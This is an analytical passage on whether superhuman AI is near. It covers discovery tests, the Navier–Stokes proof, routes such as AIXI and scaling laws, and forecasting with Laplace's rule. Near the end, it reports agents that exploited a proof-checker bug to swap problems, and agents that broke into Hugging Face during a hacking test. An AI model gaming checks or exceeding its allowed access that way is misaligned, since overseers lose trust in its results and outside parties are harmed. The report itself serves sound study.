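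GPT-1900's training text predates relativity and quantum mechanics. According to the website AI Productivity, the model has 3.3 billion parameters and learned from about 22 billion tokens, or pieces of words, of text from before 1900. Its developer, Hla, filtered out any mention of Einstein, relativity or quantum mechanics, then trained it further on about 2,600 old physics texts. *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6* describes the final stage of training for one version. The model received observations that the physics of its time couldn't explain, such as the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of a metal, and was rewarded for reasoning about why.

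That version scored 0.58 on the developer's physics test, and a later one did better. The score is weak evidence that the model can make discoveries. The developer chose which observations mattered, and that choice was a large part of the original achievement. The rewards can also steer the model towards modern physics, because whoever decides which answers to reward already knows it. Old texts are also hard to date reliably, since a scanned book from 1890 may have a modern introduction.

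A failure would also prove little, because the model is so small. Large open models have trained on 15 trillion tokens or more, over 600 times as much text as this one. The thought experiment can't be carried out as described, because it assumes that the old model gets as much text as a modern one, and far less writing than that survives from before Newton.

*The Einstein Test* (Benrimoh, Harel and colleagues, 2026) proposes a more careful version. An AI system with knowledge only up to a certain date would try to rediscover a later breakthrough, such as relativity or evolution. It could ask for experiments, and human experts would answer only if people could have done the experiment at the time. This would let the system choose its own questions, though the experts would have to avoid hinting at the discovery.

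If a system passed the test, it would show that AI can form important concepts missing from its training data, and the idea of an abstraction barrier would be much harder to defend. But the system would only have matched Einstein, because the test can only use breakthroughs that humans have already made.

### FrontierMath and the Erdős problems

General systems have improved quickly in mathematics. FrontierMath is Epoch AI's set of advanced mathematics problems with answers that a program can check. Genewein and colleagues list it among the tests that AI systems are rapidly outgrowing.

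The problems come from many fields, so few if any mathematicians could solve most of them alone. A perfect score would show that one system had the skills of many specialists, a breadth AlphaZero never had. It couldn't show that the system knew anything those specialists didn't, because the people who wrote each problem knew its answer.

The hundreds of open questions left by the mathematician Paul Erdős don't have this limitation. In October 2025, people at OpenAI announced that GPT-5 had solved ten of them. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists the problems, replied that the model had only found published solutions he hadn't known about. A few months later, mathematicians accepted some solutions that AI systems had found for themselves. Many Erdős problems are open mainly because few people have tried them, so solving one doesn't necessarily show that it was too hard for humans.

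### The Navier–Stokes proof

That excuse doesn't apply to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered prizes of $1 million each in 2000. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. The problem is whether a smooth flow in three dimensions can break down, with speeds becoming infinite in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (8 September 2026) announced that an internal system had proved that such a breakdown can happen.

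According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours*, about 10,000 copies of the system worked on the problem for 88 hours, exchanging 2.7 million messages and writing roughly 130 billion tokens. In their proof, a vortex tightens and spins faster and faster while the total energy of the fluid stays finite. Another model then spent 17 hours translating the proof into Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

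If 10,000 people worked the same number of hours, they would put in a combined 440 years of work, at 2,000 hours a year. Someone reading eight hours a day would need more than forty lifetimes to read the 130 billion tokens. This is close to what Bostrom meant by a very fast collective superintelligence, though applied to a single problem.

The proof seems to be right. On the day of the announcement, Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) treated the problem as solved. Two weeks later, NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) reported that mathematicians believed the proof to be technically correct. Once Lean accepts a proof, people mainly need to check that the statement in Lean matches the original problem. The Clay Institute hasn't accepted the solution, but its rules require publication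 followed by a wait of about two years. OpenAI doesn't intend to claim the money.

Genewein and colleagues describe the result as a proof for the "forced" problem, in which an outside force acts on the fluid. The Clay Institute's official wording allows a smooth force, so this would count as a solution, but it would leave open whether a fluid can break down without an outside force.

The evidence suggests that humans could have solved the problem with more time. Martin Hairer, a winner of the Fields Medal, told NPR that everyone had expected this to be the next of the seven problems to be solved. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of the AI company Anthropic already had a result about a related set of equations for fluids without internal friction. International Business Times reports that OpenAI started its attempt on 1 September after hearing rumours about their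 work. Even a rumour of such a result helps a mathematician, because it suggests which answer to try to prove. Howlett's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* mentions further rumours about where the proof came from, and OpenAI's denial of all the allegations.

It is less clear whether people will understand the proof. It is 166 pages long, and the Oxford mathematician James Maynard said it was very difficult to extract any human understanding from it. The difficulty may come from how the proof is written rather than from ideas that humans can't follow. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University said that the paper "is not written for humans" and could help the field after serious rewriting. Human proofs can also take years to absorb. Grigori Perelman posted his proof of the Poincaré conjecture, the only other one of the seven problems to have been solved,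 in 2002 and 2003, and experts took until about 2006 to work through it.

### Hundreds of manuscripts

Genewein and colleagues report that OpenAI has also used AI to generate hundreds of mathematical manuscripts in a single batch. Many come with Lean proofs, and specialists will have to check the others by hand.

They also mention candidate refutations of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely held belief that certain problems can't be solved quickly. If a refutation held up, AI would have shown that many experts were wrong about something fundamental. The experts could presumably still learn why, since they understand the question and know what a refutation would look like.

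A person would need several careers to write hundreds of papers. But as with the Navier–Stokes proof, the number reflects speed and the ability to run many copies, and isn't evidence that any one paper was beyond a human mathematician.

AI systems have done worse at research whose results a program can't check. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the research questions behind two unpublished papers written for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. A later run on one of the papers, using a different model, had a similar outcome.

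Most research has no automatic checker. In open-ended research, somebody has to judge whether an experiment answers the question and whether the answer is worth having, and training can't easily reward good judgment without an automatic way to measure it.

### Where the results belong on the four levels

The first level is doing better than humans at one task, the second is beating the best human at nearly every task, the third is beating large organizations of experts, and the fourth is a species jump.

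| Result | Did it learn from human work? | Level | Could humans do it with more time? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero and KataGo | No | First | Probably not play as well, but they can follow much of it |
| Chess models with weak teachers | Yes | Below the first | Yes, many people play better |
| FrontierMath | Yes | First, across many fields of mathematics | Yes, the authors knew the answers |
| Navier–Stokes proof | Yes | First, with one feature of the third | Very probably |
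| Hundreds of manuscripts | Yes | First, if they are correct | Probably |

The system that produced the Navier–Stokes proof beat everyone working on the problem, not just the best individual, which is a feature of the third level. But this was only one problem, and the third level requires beating organizations at nearly everything. None of these systems clearly reaches the second level either. General systems are far broader than AlphaZero but still uneven. Genewein and colleagues report that general systems struggle to make reliable decisions in interactive environments, and the AI that out-persuaded elite debaters did so mostly by writing more and faster.

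Game-playing programs come closest to something humans could never match. Although people have studied chess for centuries, probably no number of grandmasters without computers could beat AlphaZero in a game with normal time limits. In that narrow sense, AlphaZero passes the test that adding more people can't close the gap. But the grandmasters know the program's goal and can often see afterwards why a move was good, whereas a dog understands neither what a vaccine is for nor why it works.

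So none of these results is at the fourth level. This is weaker evidence against such a mind than it may seem, because humans set every task and could judge the results. Genewein and colleagues say that nobody knows how to build a practical test of general intelligence above the human level. A system with ideas we couldn't learn might do no better on FrontierMath than one without them, since both would score close to 100%.

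Lean offers a partial way around this, because it can confirm that a proof is valid even if no human understands it. The Navier–Stokes proof is only a month old, so it is far too early to tell whether people will come to understand it.

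## Whether anyone has a design

No AI system so far is as far beyond humans as humans are beyond dogs, but somebody might still know how to build one that is. There are degrees of knowing how to build something, and the history of the aeroplane shows four:

- A principle that would work in theory. In 1799, the English engineer George Cayley sketched a craft with fixed wings for lift and a separate means of propulsion.
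- A small working example. Cayley flew a model glider in 1804.
- A measured rule that links inputs to results. In 1901, the Wright brothers tested up to 200 wing shapes in a wind tunnel and tabulated the lift that each one produced.
- A complete design. The Wrights' aeroplane of 1903 had an engine, propellers and controls that worked together, and it carried a person.

Engineers can use a measured rule to calculate what a machine will do before they build it. They can't do this with a principle or a small example, since many things that work on a small scale fail on a large one.

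People have proposed five main routes to a greater mind: an ideal agent defined mathematically, larger versions of today's systems, large groups of systems, copies of human brains, and machines that do the research themselves. Researchers may understand well how a route could lead to human-level AI but hardly understand how it could lead to a mind as far beyond humans as humans are beyond dogs, so each route needs a separate grade for each goal.

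### AIXI

AIXI is the agent with the highest possible Legg–Hutter score. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, calls it a mathematical "solution" of the AI problem, and the quotation marks are his. On each turn, the agent takes an action and receives an observation and a reward. It chooses the action as follows:

1. Consider every computer program that could be the world, meaning every program that turns the agent's actions into observations and rewards.
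2. Discard the programs that contradict anything that has happened so far.
3. Give each remaining program a weight that halves with every extra bit of length.
4. For each possible plan, work out the total reward that each program predicts, and average these totals by weight.
5. Take the first action of the best plan, see what happens, and start again.

Hutter writes all of this in one line:

aₖ = arg max(aₖ) Σ(oₖrₖ) … max(aₘ) Σ(oₘrₘ) [rₖ + … + rₘ] × Σ(q) 2^(−ℓ(q))

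- aₖ, oₖ and rₖ are the action, observation and reward on turn k, and m is the last turn of the agent's life.
- q is a program, and ℓ(q) is its length in bits.
- The last sum covers only the programs that, given the actions a₁ to aₘ, produce exactly the observations and rewards o₁r₁ to oₘrₘ.
- The maximums and sums alternate because the agent chooses its own actions but has to average over the world's responses.

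Suppose an agent has pressed a lever nine times and received a coin each time. A 10-bit program that always pays a coin fits this history, and so does a 13-bit program that pays nine coins and then stops. The shorter program has 2³ = 8 times the weight. If these were the only two programs, the agent would assign a probability of 8/9 to getting a coin on the next press. If no coin came, it would permanently discard the shorter program.

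AIXI's score is an upper bound because AIXI always takes the action with the highest average reward across the environments that the score covers. Genewein and colleagues note that a more specialized program may still do better on a particular set of tasks, and that AIXI is sure to overtake it only as the set grows broader. The bound doesn't show how far above humans a mind could score, because nobody can calculate AIXI's score or a human's.

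No computer can run AIXI, because it would have to consider infinitely many programs and solve the halting problem. *On the Computability of AIXI* (2015) proves that AIXI is not even limit-computable, although Hutter had described it that way. If an agent is limit-computable, a computer can produce a series of guesses at its next action and eventually settle on the right one, though nobody would know when it had settled. With AIXI, two actions can be so close in value that the guesses never settle. However, an agent that accepts any action within a small margin of the best one is limit-computable.

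Versions with a time limit are possible but require an enormous amount of computation. *Towards a Universal Theory of Artificial Intelligence* describes one that takes every possible decision-making program up to a length of l bits, runs each for a time t, and uses the best output. Each turn then takes about 2^l × t. If l is 100 bits and each program gets a millionth of a second, one turn takes about 40 quadrillion years. Ten times as much computing power would allow programs only about 3.3 bits longer in the same time.

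*A Monte Carlo AIXI Approximation* (2009) describes a version of AIXI that runs on an ordinary workstation. It considers only simple models that predict the next bit of experience from the most recent ones, instead of all programs, and it samples possible futures at random instead of examining them all. It had to learn each game without being given the rules. It needed 500,000 turns of experience and about four seconds of search per move to play noughts and crosses almost as well as possible against an opponent who moved at random. It also learned a poker game with three cards and a version of Pac-Man, which it played reasonably well although it could see only its surroundings. It sought food and ran from ghosts, but hadn't learned to chase them after eating a power pill, when they are vulnerable.

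A working example exists, but the simplifications that make it practical also remove AIXI's generality. In noughts and crosses, the agent's models used only the last 64 bits of experience. If something further back determined what happened next, the agent could not learn it however long it practised.

### Larger versions of present systems

Developers do have a measured rule for language models, called a scaling law. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models and fitted a formula to their errors:

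error = 1.69 + 406 / N^0.34 + 411 / D^0.28

- N is the number of parameters in the model.
- D is the number of tokens in the training text.
- The error measures how much the next token surprises the model on average.

Their main model, Chinchilla, had 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. The formula gives it an error of 1.94, which is about the uncertainty of choosing among 6.9 equally likely next tokens. Training a model with ten times the parameters on ten times the text would take about 100 times the computing power and lower the error to 1.81, or 6.1 equally likely tokens. With unlimited parameters and text, the error would still be 1.69, because people's choice of words is partly unpredictable.

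Rules like this have worked well within the range researchers have tested and some distance beyond it, but they are less certain further out. Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues at Epoch AI refitted the same data in 2024 and put the lowest possible error at about 1.82, so by their formula no model could reach the 1.81 that the original formula predicts.

A scaling law also doesn't predict which new abilities a larger model will have. Suppose a task takes ten steps and fails if any step is wrong. A model that gets 80% of steps right completes the task 11% of the time. That rises to 35% if it gets 90% of steps right, and to 90% if it gets 99% right. Steady progress on single steps can therefore look like a sudden new ability. Genewein and colleagues report that at least some apparent jumps may come from the choice of measure. But the error on text alone isn't enough to work out how many steps a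 task has or how often the model would get each one right.

Learning from human text doesn't necessarily limit a model to human ability. Yudkowsky pointed out in 2023 that predicting text can be harder than writing it. For example, someone can multiply two large prime numbers and write down the product followed by the primes. To predict the primes from the product, a model would have to factor it, which may be beyond any human. But passages like this are rare, so a model could get very close to the lowest possible error without learning to factor.

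Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute grows about tenfold a year. They multiply three yearly growth rates:

1.5 (computing power per dollar) × 2.5 (spending) × 3 (efficiency of algorithms) = 11.25

They round this down to tenfold growth a year because each rate is uncertain. Over ten years, that would multiply effective compute by 10 billion. They also cite an estimate that algorithms become six times as efficient each year, which would raise the ten-year factor to about 30 trillion.

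These figures measure the efficiency of algorithms, meaning how much less computing power a new one needs to match an old result, such as a 2012 program's score at recognizing images. They show how quickly the computing power needed for existing abilities is falling, but not how much more capable AI will become, since a system that needs a tenth of the computing power to train isn't ten times as intelligent.

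More computing power may also stop helping. Searching through every hypothesis is far too slow, as attempts to approximate AIXI show, so designers build in assumptions that narrow the search. Someone who assumes that two quantities are related by a straight line can learn the relation from two points, but will never learn a curve, however many points they see. Genewein and colleagues argue that built-in assumptions typically speed up learning but eventually cap performance, and that getting past the cap takes a new idea rather than more computing power.

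Nobody knows how capable today's systems could become. Genewein and colleagues find some theoretical support for the view that present methods could lead to superintelligence. Training a large network to predict text resembles the part of AIXI that learns about the world, and developers could add the part that plans. But they call these arguments neither complete nor conclusive, and note that today's models still have trouble learning continuously, handling very long tasks and planning reliably.

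A shortage of inputs could stop the growth earlier. Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate that developers may run out of high-quality text later this decade, although simulations and the systems' own checked work could supply more data. Chips can also spend so much time exchanging data that adding more of them helps little. Spending can't keep growing unless AI earns enough to pay for it. Governments might also slow development after accidents or a public backlash, though competition between countries could prevent this.

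### Many human-level systems working together

If individual systems stopped improving at the human level, developers could still run more of them. Genewein and colleagues cite a rough estimate that the number of AI systems running at once could grow 25-fold a year.

A million such systems might achieve more than a million people. A human organization needs layers of managers because nobody can talk to thousands of colleagues, and information gets lost between the layers. The head of a company staffed by AI systems could, more or less literally, talk to every employee. Copies of a system would also start with its experience and could pool what they learned later.

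But copies may have the same blind spots. If each member of a group of 101 has a 60% chance of answering a yes-or-no question correctly, and their mistakes are independent, the majority will be right about 98% of the time. If all 101 are copies that fail on the same questions, the majority will be right only 60% of the time. Human groups also benefit from specialists who know different things. According to Genewein and colleagues, specialization in today's AI groups is often superficial, and most of their gains come from working in parallel.

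Researchers have no measured rule for how much more a group can do when it has more members. Early studies suggest that this depends on how easily the task can be split up and how the group is organized. Genewein and colleagues list such "multi-agent scaling laws" among the open questions. They don't know for which tasks a group becomes more intelligent than its members, or when it would be better to use the same computing power for one larger system.

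Such a group could meet DeepMind's bar for superintelligence even if each member could understand all of the group's ideas on its own. Much closer connections between the members might change this, but there is no theory of how close they would have to be.

### Copying a brain

To emulate a brain, engineers would preserve it, cut it into extremely thin slices and photograph them with an electron microscope. They would then trace every neuron and connection through the slices and write a program that simulates how signals pass between the neurons.

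Researchers have done a simple version of this with a fruit fly. In 2024, the FlyWire project published a wiring map of an adult fly's brain, with about 139,000 neurons and 50 million connections. Philip Shiu and colleagues used the map to build a simplified computer model of the whole brain. When they activated the model's sugar-sensing neurons, it predicted which other neurons would help start the fly's feeding movements, and experiments on real flies confirmed many of the predictions.

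A human brain has about 600,000 times as many neurons as a fly's. A wiring map leaves out much of what an emulation would need, such as each connection's strength and how it changes with learning. Nobody has a measured rule for how much of this detail a simulation can omit and still behave like the original.

Brain emulation is attractive as a route to human-level AI mainly because engineers could copy a mind without understanding how it works. For the same reason, it offers little help in going beyond human level. Better hardware would give only a faster mind or more copies of it. Any other improvement would require changing the brain's structure, and a map of the brain doesn't show which changes would help. Researchers could try changes on copies and keep the ones that worked, but they would then be searching for a design, starting from the human brain.

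### Letting machines find the design

The fifth route, recursive self-improvement, leaves this search to AI systems. Genewein and colleagues describe three ways it could work and compare them with genes, culture and cooperation in human evolution. AI systems can write better programs and design better chips for their successors. They can produce proofs, tools and other material that later systems learn from. They can also divide work more efficiently and use the resources they save to add more systems.

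Many models of this process lead to a single equation, which Ord examines in detail:

dA/dt = k × A^r

- A is the capability of the AI systems, and dA/dt is how fast it is growing.
- k is a constant that sets the overall speed.
- r describes how strongly capability feeds back into progress. When A doubles, the speed of progress changes by a factor of 2^r.

Each doubling of A therefore takes 2^(1−r) times as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes a year, the next ones take:

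| r | Second doubling | Third doubling | Ten doublings in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 17 months | 24 months | 75 years |
| 1 | 12 months | 12 months | 10 years |
| 2 | 6 months | 3 months | Just under 2 years |

When r is below 1, progress continues but each doubling takes longer. When r is exactly 1, growth is exponential. When r is above 1, the doublings come so quickly that A becomes infinite by a fixed date. In the last row, that date is two years after the start. Ord doubts that anyone in the field literally expects this. The equation would stop being accurate before then, but it might still describe a very large increase.

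In one common version of the model, r = 1 + λ − β, where λ measures how well researchers work in parallel and β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. The value of λ is 1 if twice as many researchers get twice as much done, and lower if they duplicate one another's work. If the amount of hardware stays the same, growth is therefore faster than exponential when λ is larger than β.

In this version, A stands for efficiency, or how much research AI systems can do with a given amount of computing power, rather than intelligence. Ord says the model describes an "efficiency explosion", and that an intelligence explosion still needs to be modelled. He considers the model something of a lower bound, because AI researchers could work on intelligence as well as efficiency. But a billionfold increase in A could mean a billion times as many researchers of the same quality, which is not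 a jump like the one from dogs to humans.

### How long each round takes

The equation treats improvement as continuous, but AI systems improve in rounds. Ord calls the length of a round the generation time. A system may need only seconds to redesign the software around a model, but training a better model takes months, and developing a new way to make chips can take decades.

If no round can be shorter than a day, for example, capability can't become infinite by any date, however much each round adds. Only a finite number of rounds fit into the time available, and each adds a finite amount. Capability can become infinite by some date only if the rounds shrink towards zero fast enough for their total length to be finite. Infinitely many rounds would fit into four years if they lasted two years, one year, six months and so on. Rounds of a year, half a year, a third of a year, a quarter of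 a year and so on also shrink towards zero, but too slowly, and their total length grows without limit.

Ord thinks it very unlikely that rounds could become arbitrarily short. He finds it plausible that progress would speed up as machines took over from human researchers, continue at a fast exponential rate, and then level off. This could still be dangerous, because if AI made research ten times as fast, a decade of progress would take a year.

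He also shows that no measurement over a limited period can settle whether growth will become infinite, because that depends on how the curve continues. A species jump might not require infinite growth, since a finite number of improvements could be enough. Infinite growth might also be insufficient, because, as Ord points out, even with unlimited computing power, today's kinds of system might stay below human level at tasks where no program can score the answers.

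### Thorstad's objections

David Thorstad objects that ideas become harder to find. His main evidence is that doubling the density of computer chips now takes 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. Genewein and colleagues reply that if effective compute keeps growing at its current rate, developers could run 18 times as many artificial researchers after little more than a year.

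The figure is weaker evidence for Thorstad than it seems. It covers about 43 years, during which chip density doubled around 21 times, so each doubling needed only about 14% more researchers than the one before. If each doubling also allowed twice as many artificial researchers to run, their number would grow much faster than the number needed.

Thorstad also argues that the slowest part of a process limits the whole, and this objection is harder to answer. If half the time needed to improve an AI goes into experiments that can't be sped up, infinitely fast researchers would only double the pace. Genewein and colleagues accept that experiments and chip manufacturing would slow the process, though better researchers might need fewer experiments.

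His last piece of evidence is that exponential growth in computing power has brought only steady, roughly linear gains in fields such as chess and weather forecasting. But as with Elo ratings, whether gains look linear depends on the scale, and nobody knows which scale is relevant to an intelligence explosion.

### How much AI speeds up AI research

AI systems already do a large share of the work at the companies that build them. Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that its model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company adopted in May, up from a few per cent before February 2025. In September, Anthropic added that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. People still supervised this work, and Anthropic used its own models to rate how much of it Claude led.

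OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) announced an "automated research intern", which can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days. People still choose what to work on. According to Help Net Security's report on the announcement, more than half of the successful tasks that lasted four to eight hours needed human help.

These figures measure how much of the work AI does, not how much faster the research goes. A study of other software work by Demirer, Musolff and Yang, which MIT Sloan reported in September 2026, found that AI increased coding activity by up to 180% but the number of software releases by only 30%.

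If AI were greatly speeding up AI research as a whole, AI systems should be improving faster. Epoch AI's figures from September 2026 don't clearly show this. Its capabilities index had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. From GPT-5 in August 2025 to GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it rose from 150 to 167, or about 16 points a year. Without AI's help, progress might have slowed as the research got harder. AI also led much of the work for only a few of the months the index covers.

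### Whether delegating the search is enough

Evolution produced the human brain without a design, so nobody needs to know the design of a greater mind in advance. But evolution needed organisms to start from, a source of variation, and a test, survival and reproduction, that kept the better variants. A search by machines would need equivalents of all three, and the test is the hardest to provide.

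Nobody has a perfect test for general intelligence above the human level, as there is for chess. Genewein and colleagues call this the evaluation problem. People can't judge a system's answers by comparing them with their own if their own are worse, and checking each answer by hand would be too slow. Without a good test, the search for better systems may stall or produce systems that are better only at passing the test used.

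Genewein and colleagues describe an experiment in which a group of AI agents had to prove increasingly difficult conjectures for a simulated mathematics conference. One agent found a bug in the proof checker that let it replace a problem with a trivial one. Other agents copied the trick, but several reported the cheating and eventually organized a boycott. In a more serious case in July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test of their hacking skills. METR investigated and concluded in August that the agents seemed to be mainly trying to learn how the scoring worked.

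Developers could use AI to write new tests, or they could judge systems by open-ended goals such as scientific progress. Such goals would be harder to exhaust, but the results would come slowly and be difficult to compare.

Delegating the search therefore means we no longer need a design, but we do need a reliable way of searching. This is easier in one respect, because a test can be much simpler than whatever passes it. For example, the rules of chess fit on a page, while the AlphaZero network that plays it contains millions of numbers. But nobody has a test that would reliably distinguish a mind as far beyond humans as humans are beyond dogs from one that merely does human work faster, and without such a test, a search can't select for the first kind.

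### Grading the five routes

| Route | For human-level AI | For a species jump |
|---|---|---|
| AIXI | A principle, with small working examples in simple games | A principle, if there is enough room above humans |
| Larger versions of present systems | Working examples of many of the abilities, and a measured rule for error on text | A conjecture |
| Groups of AI systems | Not a separate route, since the members must already be at that level | A conjecture that close connections could create a better mind |
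| Brain emulation | A principle, with a simplified working example in a fly | No principle, because a copy is no better than the original |
| Recursive self-improvement | A principle, with a partial working example under human supervision | A principle, if the gains don't run out and a good enough test exists |

Nobody has a complete design, by any route, for human-level AI or for a mind as far beyond humans as humans are beyond dogs. The only measured rule predicts a model's error in predicting text, and nobody has worked out what error would correspond to human-level AI, let alone to the more advanced mind.

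### What researchers say about present methods

Leading researchers disagree about whether present methods are enough, but their statements mostly concern human-level AI or the automation of research. In January 2025, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote in *Reflections* that the company was "now confident we know how to build AGI". He said it was also beginning to aim for superintelligence, but he didn't claim to know how to build that.

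The companies' more recent statements are about AI that improves AI. In May 2026, The Decoder reported that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, saw a roughly 60% chance that an AI system would build its own successor without human involvement by the end of 2028. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, wrote that recursive self-improvement "is starting to happen across the industry". OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. None of these statements implies a jump as large as the one from dogs to humans, because a successor built without human help could be only slightly better than the system that built it.

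Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, says language models are "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence, the French magazine Alliancy reported in September 2026. He thinks AI needs to learn how the physical world works from video and other sensory data, then use that knowledge to plan. Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, said in a November 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel that the field was leaving an age of scaling and returning to an age of research. He argued that today's models generalize much worse than people. LeCun and Sutskever each run or helped found a company that depends on his view being right.

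Genewein and colleagues quote Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who said in 2025 that "there's still something missing", because no AI system could have discovered general relativity from what Einstein knew. They report a fairly broad consensus that the basic recipe of training a large network on human data and then fine-tuning it won't produce human-level AI. But they think the missing parts, such as the ability to keep learning after training, might add to present methods rather than replace them.

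A survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, published in March 2025, supports their account. Of 475 respondents, most of them academics, 76% thought scaling up the approaches of the time was unlikely or very unlikely to produce human-level AI. They answered before AI systems had proved any major open conjecture or led any sizeable share of AI research, and some may have changed their minds since.

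## What a missing example and a missing design do to a forecast

Nobody has seen a mind as far beyond humans as humans are beyond dogs, so we can't rule out that such a mind is impossible, in which case every forecast date is wrong. Nobody has a design known to produce one either, so somebody has to make a discovery first, and people are bad at predicting when discoveries will happen.

### Splitting the forecast into factors

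For such a mind to exist by 2060, say, it has to be possible, somebody has to find a design by then, and somebody has to build it. The chance of all this is

chance it is possible × chance of finding a design by 2060, if it is possible × chance of building it by 2060, if someone finds a design

Suppose, purely for illustration, that these chances are 0.8, 0.5 and 0.7. The forecast is then 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.28.

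A completely convincing argument that brains are far from the limit of intelligence would show that such a mind is possible and raise the first factor to 1. The forecast would rise by only seven percentage points, to 0.35. Finding a design that was sure to work would raise both of the first two factors to 1 and the forecast to 0.7.

The last factor depends partly on what people decide. AI Impacts expects that somebody would build superhuman AI if they could, because it would be worth at least as much as the world's labour market, but adds that social or legal consequences could outweigh the profits. In *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario by the AI Futures Project, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030, but the American and Chinese governments delay it until 2040. The project presents this as a recommendation rather than a prediction.

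Splitting a forecast into steps can also mislead. Forecasters have to estimate the chance of each step assuming that the earlier ones have already come true, and those who forget this count the same doubt twice. Adding more steps also tends to lower the answer, since even ten steps with a 90% chance each give a combined chance of only 35%. Yudkowsky calls this the multiple-stage fallacy.

### How doubt about possibility moves the median

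Many forecasts give a median, the date by which the event has a 50% chance of having happened. If a forecast assumes the event is possible, but there is a 20% chance that it isn't, each of the forecast's probabilities has to be multiplied by 0.8. The overall median is then the date by which the original forecast gives a 62.5% chance, because 0.5 / 0.8 = 0.625.

| Chance that it is impossible | Where the overall median falls in the forecast that assumes possibility |
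|---|---|
| 0% | 50th percentile |
| 20% | 62.5th percentile |
| 40% | 83rd percentile |
| 50% or more | There is no median date |

If someone thinks there is at least a 50% chance that such a mind can't be built, their overall probability that it will be built never exceeds one half, however far ahead they forecast. They can still think it might be built soon.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that in April and May 2026 its panel of AI experts gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming that happens, their median year for it was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Multiplying by 0.8 gives overall chances of 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. The overall median is then around 2057, so a headline that gave only 2050 would be about seven years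 too early.

This figure is approximate because it combines the medians of two separate questions. The other 20% includes AGI that arrives after 2100 and systems that the panel can't agree about, so it isn't the chance of impossibility. Forecasting what a panel will say is also different from forecasting the event, and readers of the institute's *Introducing LEAP* criticized it for blurring the two in an earlier question.

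The panel's AGI would outperform nine in ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of their useful tasks, for no more than five times the cost. This is more demanding than matching a typical human but far short of a leap as large as the one from dogs to humans.

### Laplace's rule

None of this says how to choose the second factor, the chance of finding an unknown design by some date. One approach is to count failures. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace asked how confident somebody should be that the sun will rise tomorrow if they know only that it has risen every day so far. He assumed that each day has the same unknown chance of a sunrise and that, before any observations, every value of that chance is equally likely. The same assumptions give a rule for failures. After n failures and no successes, the chance that the next attempt succeeds is

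1 / (n + 2)

Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, applied this to AGI, which he defined as programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, for no more money. He counted 64 yearly failures by 2020, starting from the 1956 workshop at Dartmouth College where the field of AI began. That gives a 1/66 chance of AGI in the next year and about a 20% chance by 2036.

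But with no failures yet, the rule gives a chance of 1/2. Someone who used it in 1956 would have expected even odds of AGI within a year, before anyone had properly started. Davidson therefore lets the forecaster choose the chance of success in the first year. If it is 1/X, the simplest version of his method gives the following chance after n failures:

1 / (X + n)

A first-year chance of 1/X means roughly even odds of success within the first X years. Laplace's rule is the case where X is 2. Davidson chose X by asking how often people succeed at similar projects, such as when a serious scientific field is explicitly trying to build an ambitious but feasible technology. He favoured first-year chances between 1/1000 and 1/100, and thought anything above 1/50 would be hard to justify.

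### Seventy failures

Suppose a forecaster counts 70 yearly failures since 1956 and started with a 20% chance that the goal was impossible. With a first-year chance of 1/300, the calculation is:

1. If the goal is possible, the chance of 70 failures in a row is 299/369, or 81%. If it is impossible, the chance is 100%.
2. The failures therefore raise the chance of impossibility from 20% to 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.81), or about 24%.
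3. If the goal is possible, the chance of success in the next ten years is 10/379, or 2.6%. Multiplying by the 76% chance that it is possible gives about 2%.

Other first-year chances give very different results:

| First-year chance | Chance of 70 failures, if possible | Chance of impossibility now | Chance of success in the next decade |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/1000 | 93% | 21% | 0.7% |
| 1/300 | 81% | 24% | 2% |
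| 1/100 | 59% | 30% | 4% |
| 1/20 | 21% | 54% | 5% |
| 1/2 | 1.4% | 95% | 0.7% |

Someone who expected the project to take centuries has learned almost nothing from 70 failures, but for someone who expected success in a year or two, the only explanation in this calculation is that the goal is impossible. The top and bottom rows give the same chance of success in the next decade because the goal is probably possible but slow to reach in the top row, and probably impossible in the bottom row.

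The failures are the same in every row, so the differences come entirely from what the forecaster believed in 1956. The extreme result in the last row also depends partly on the choice of time unit. If the forecaster counted months instead, with a chance of 1/2 in the first month, nothing about AI would be different, but the chance of impossibility would be 99.5% and the chance for the next decade would be about 0.06%.

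Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, was a less extreme optimist. In 1965 he predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. His prediction resembles the 1/20 row, where the failures raise the chance of impossibility to about one half. A forecaster could reasonably conclude instead that Simon had underestimated the difficulty.

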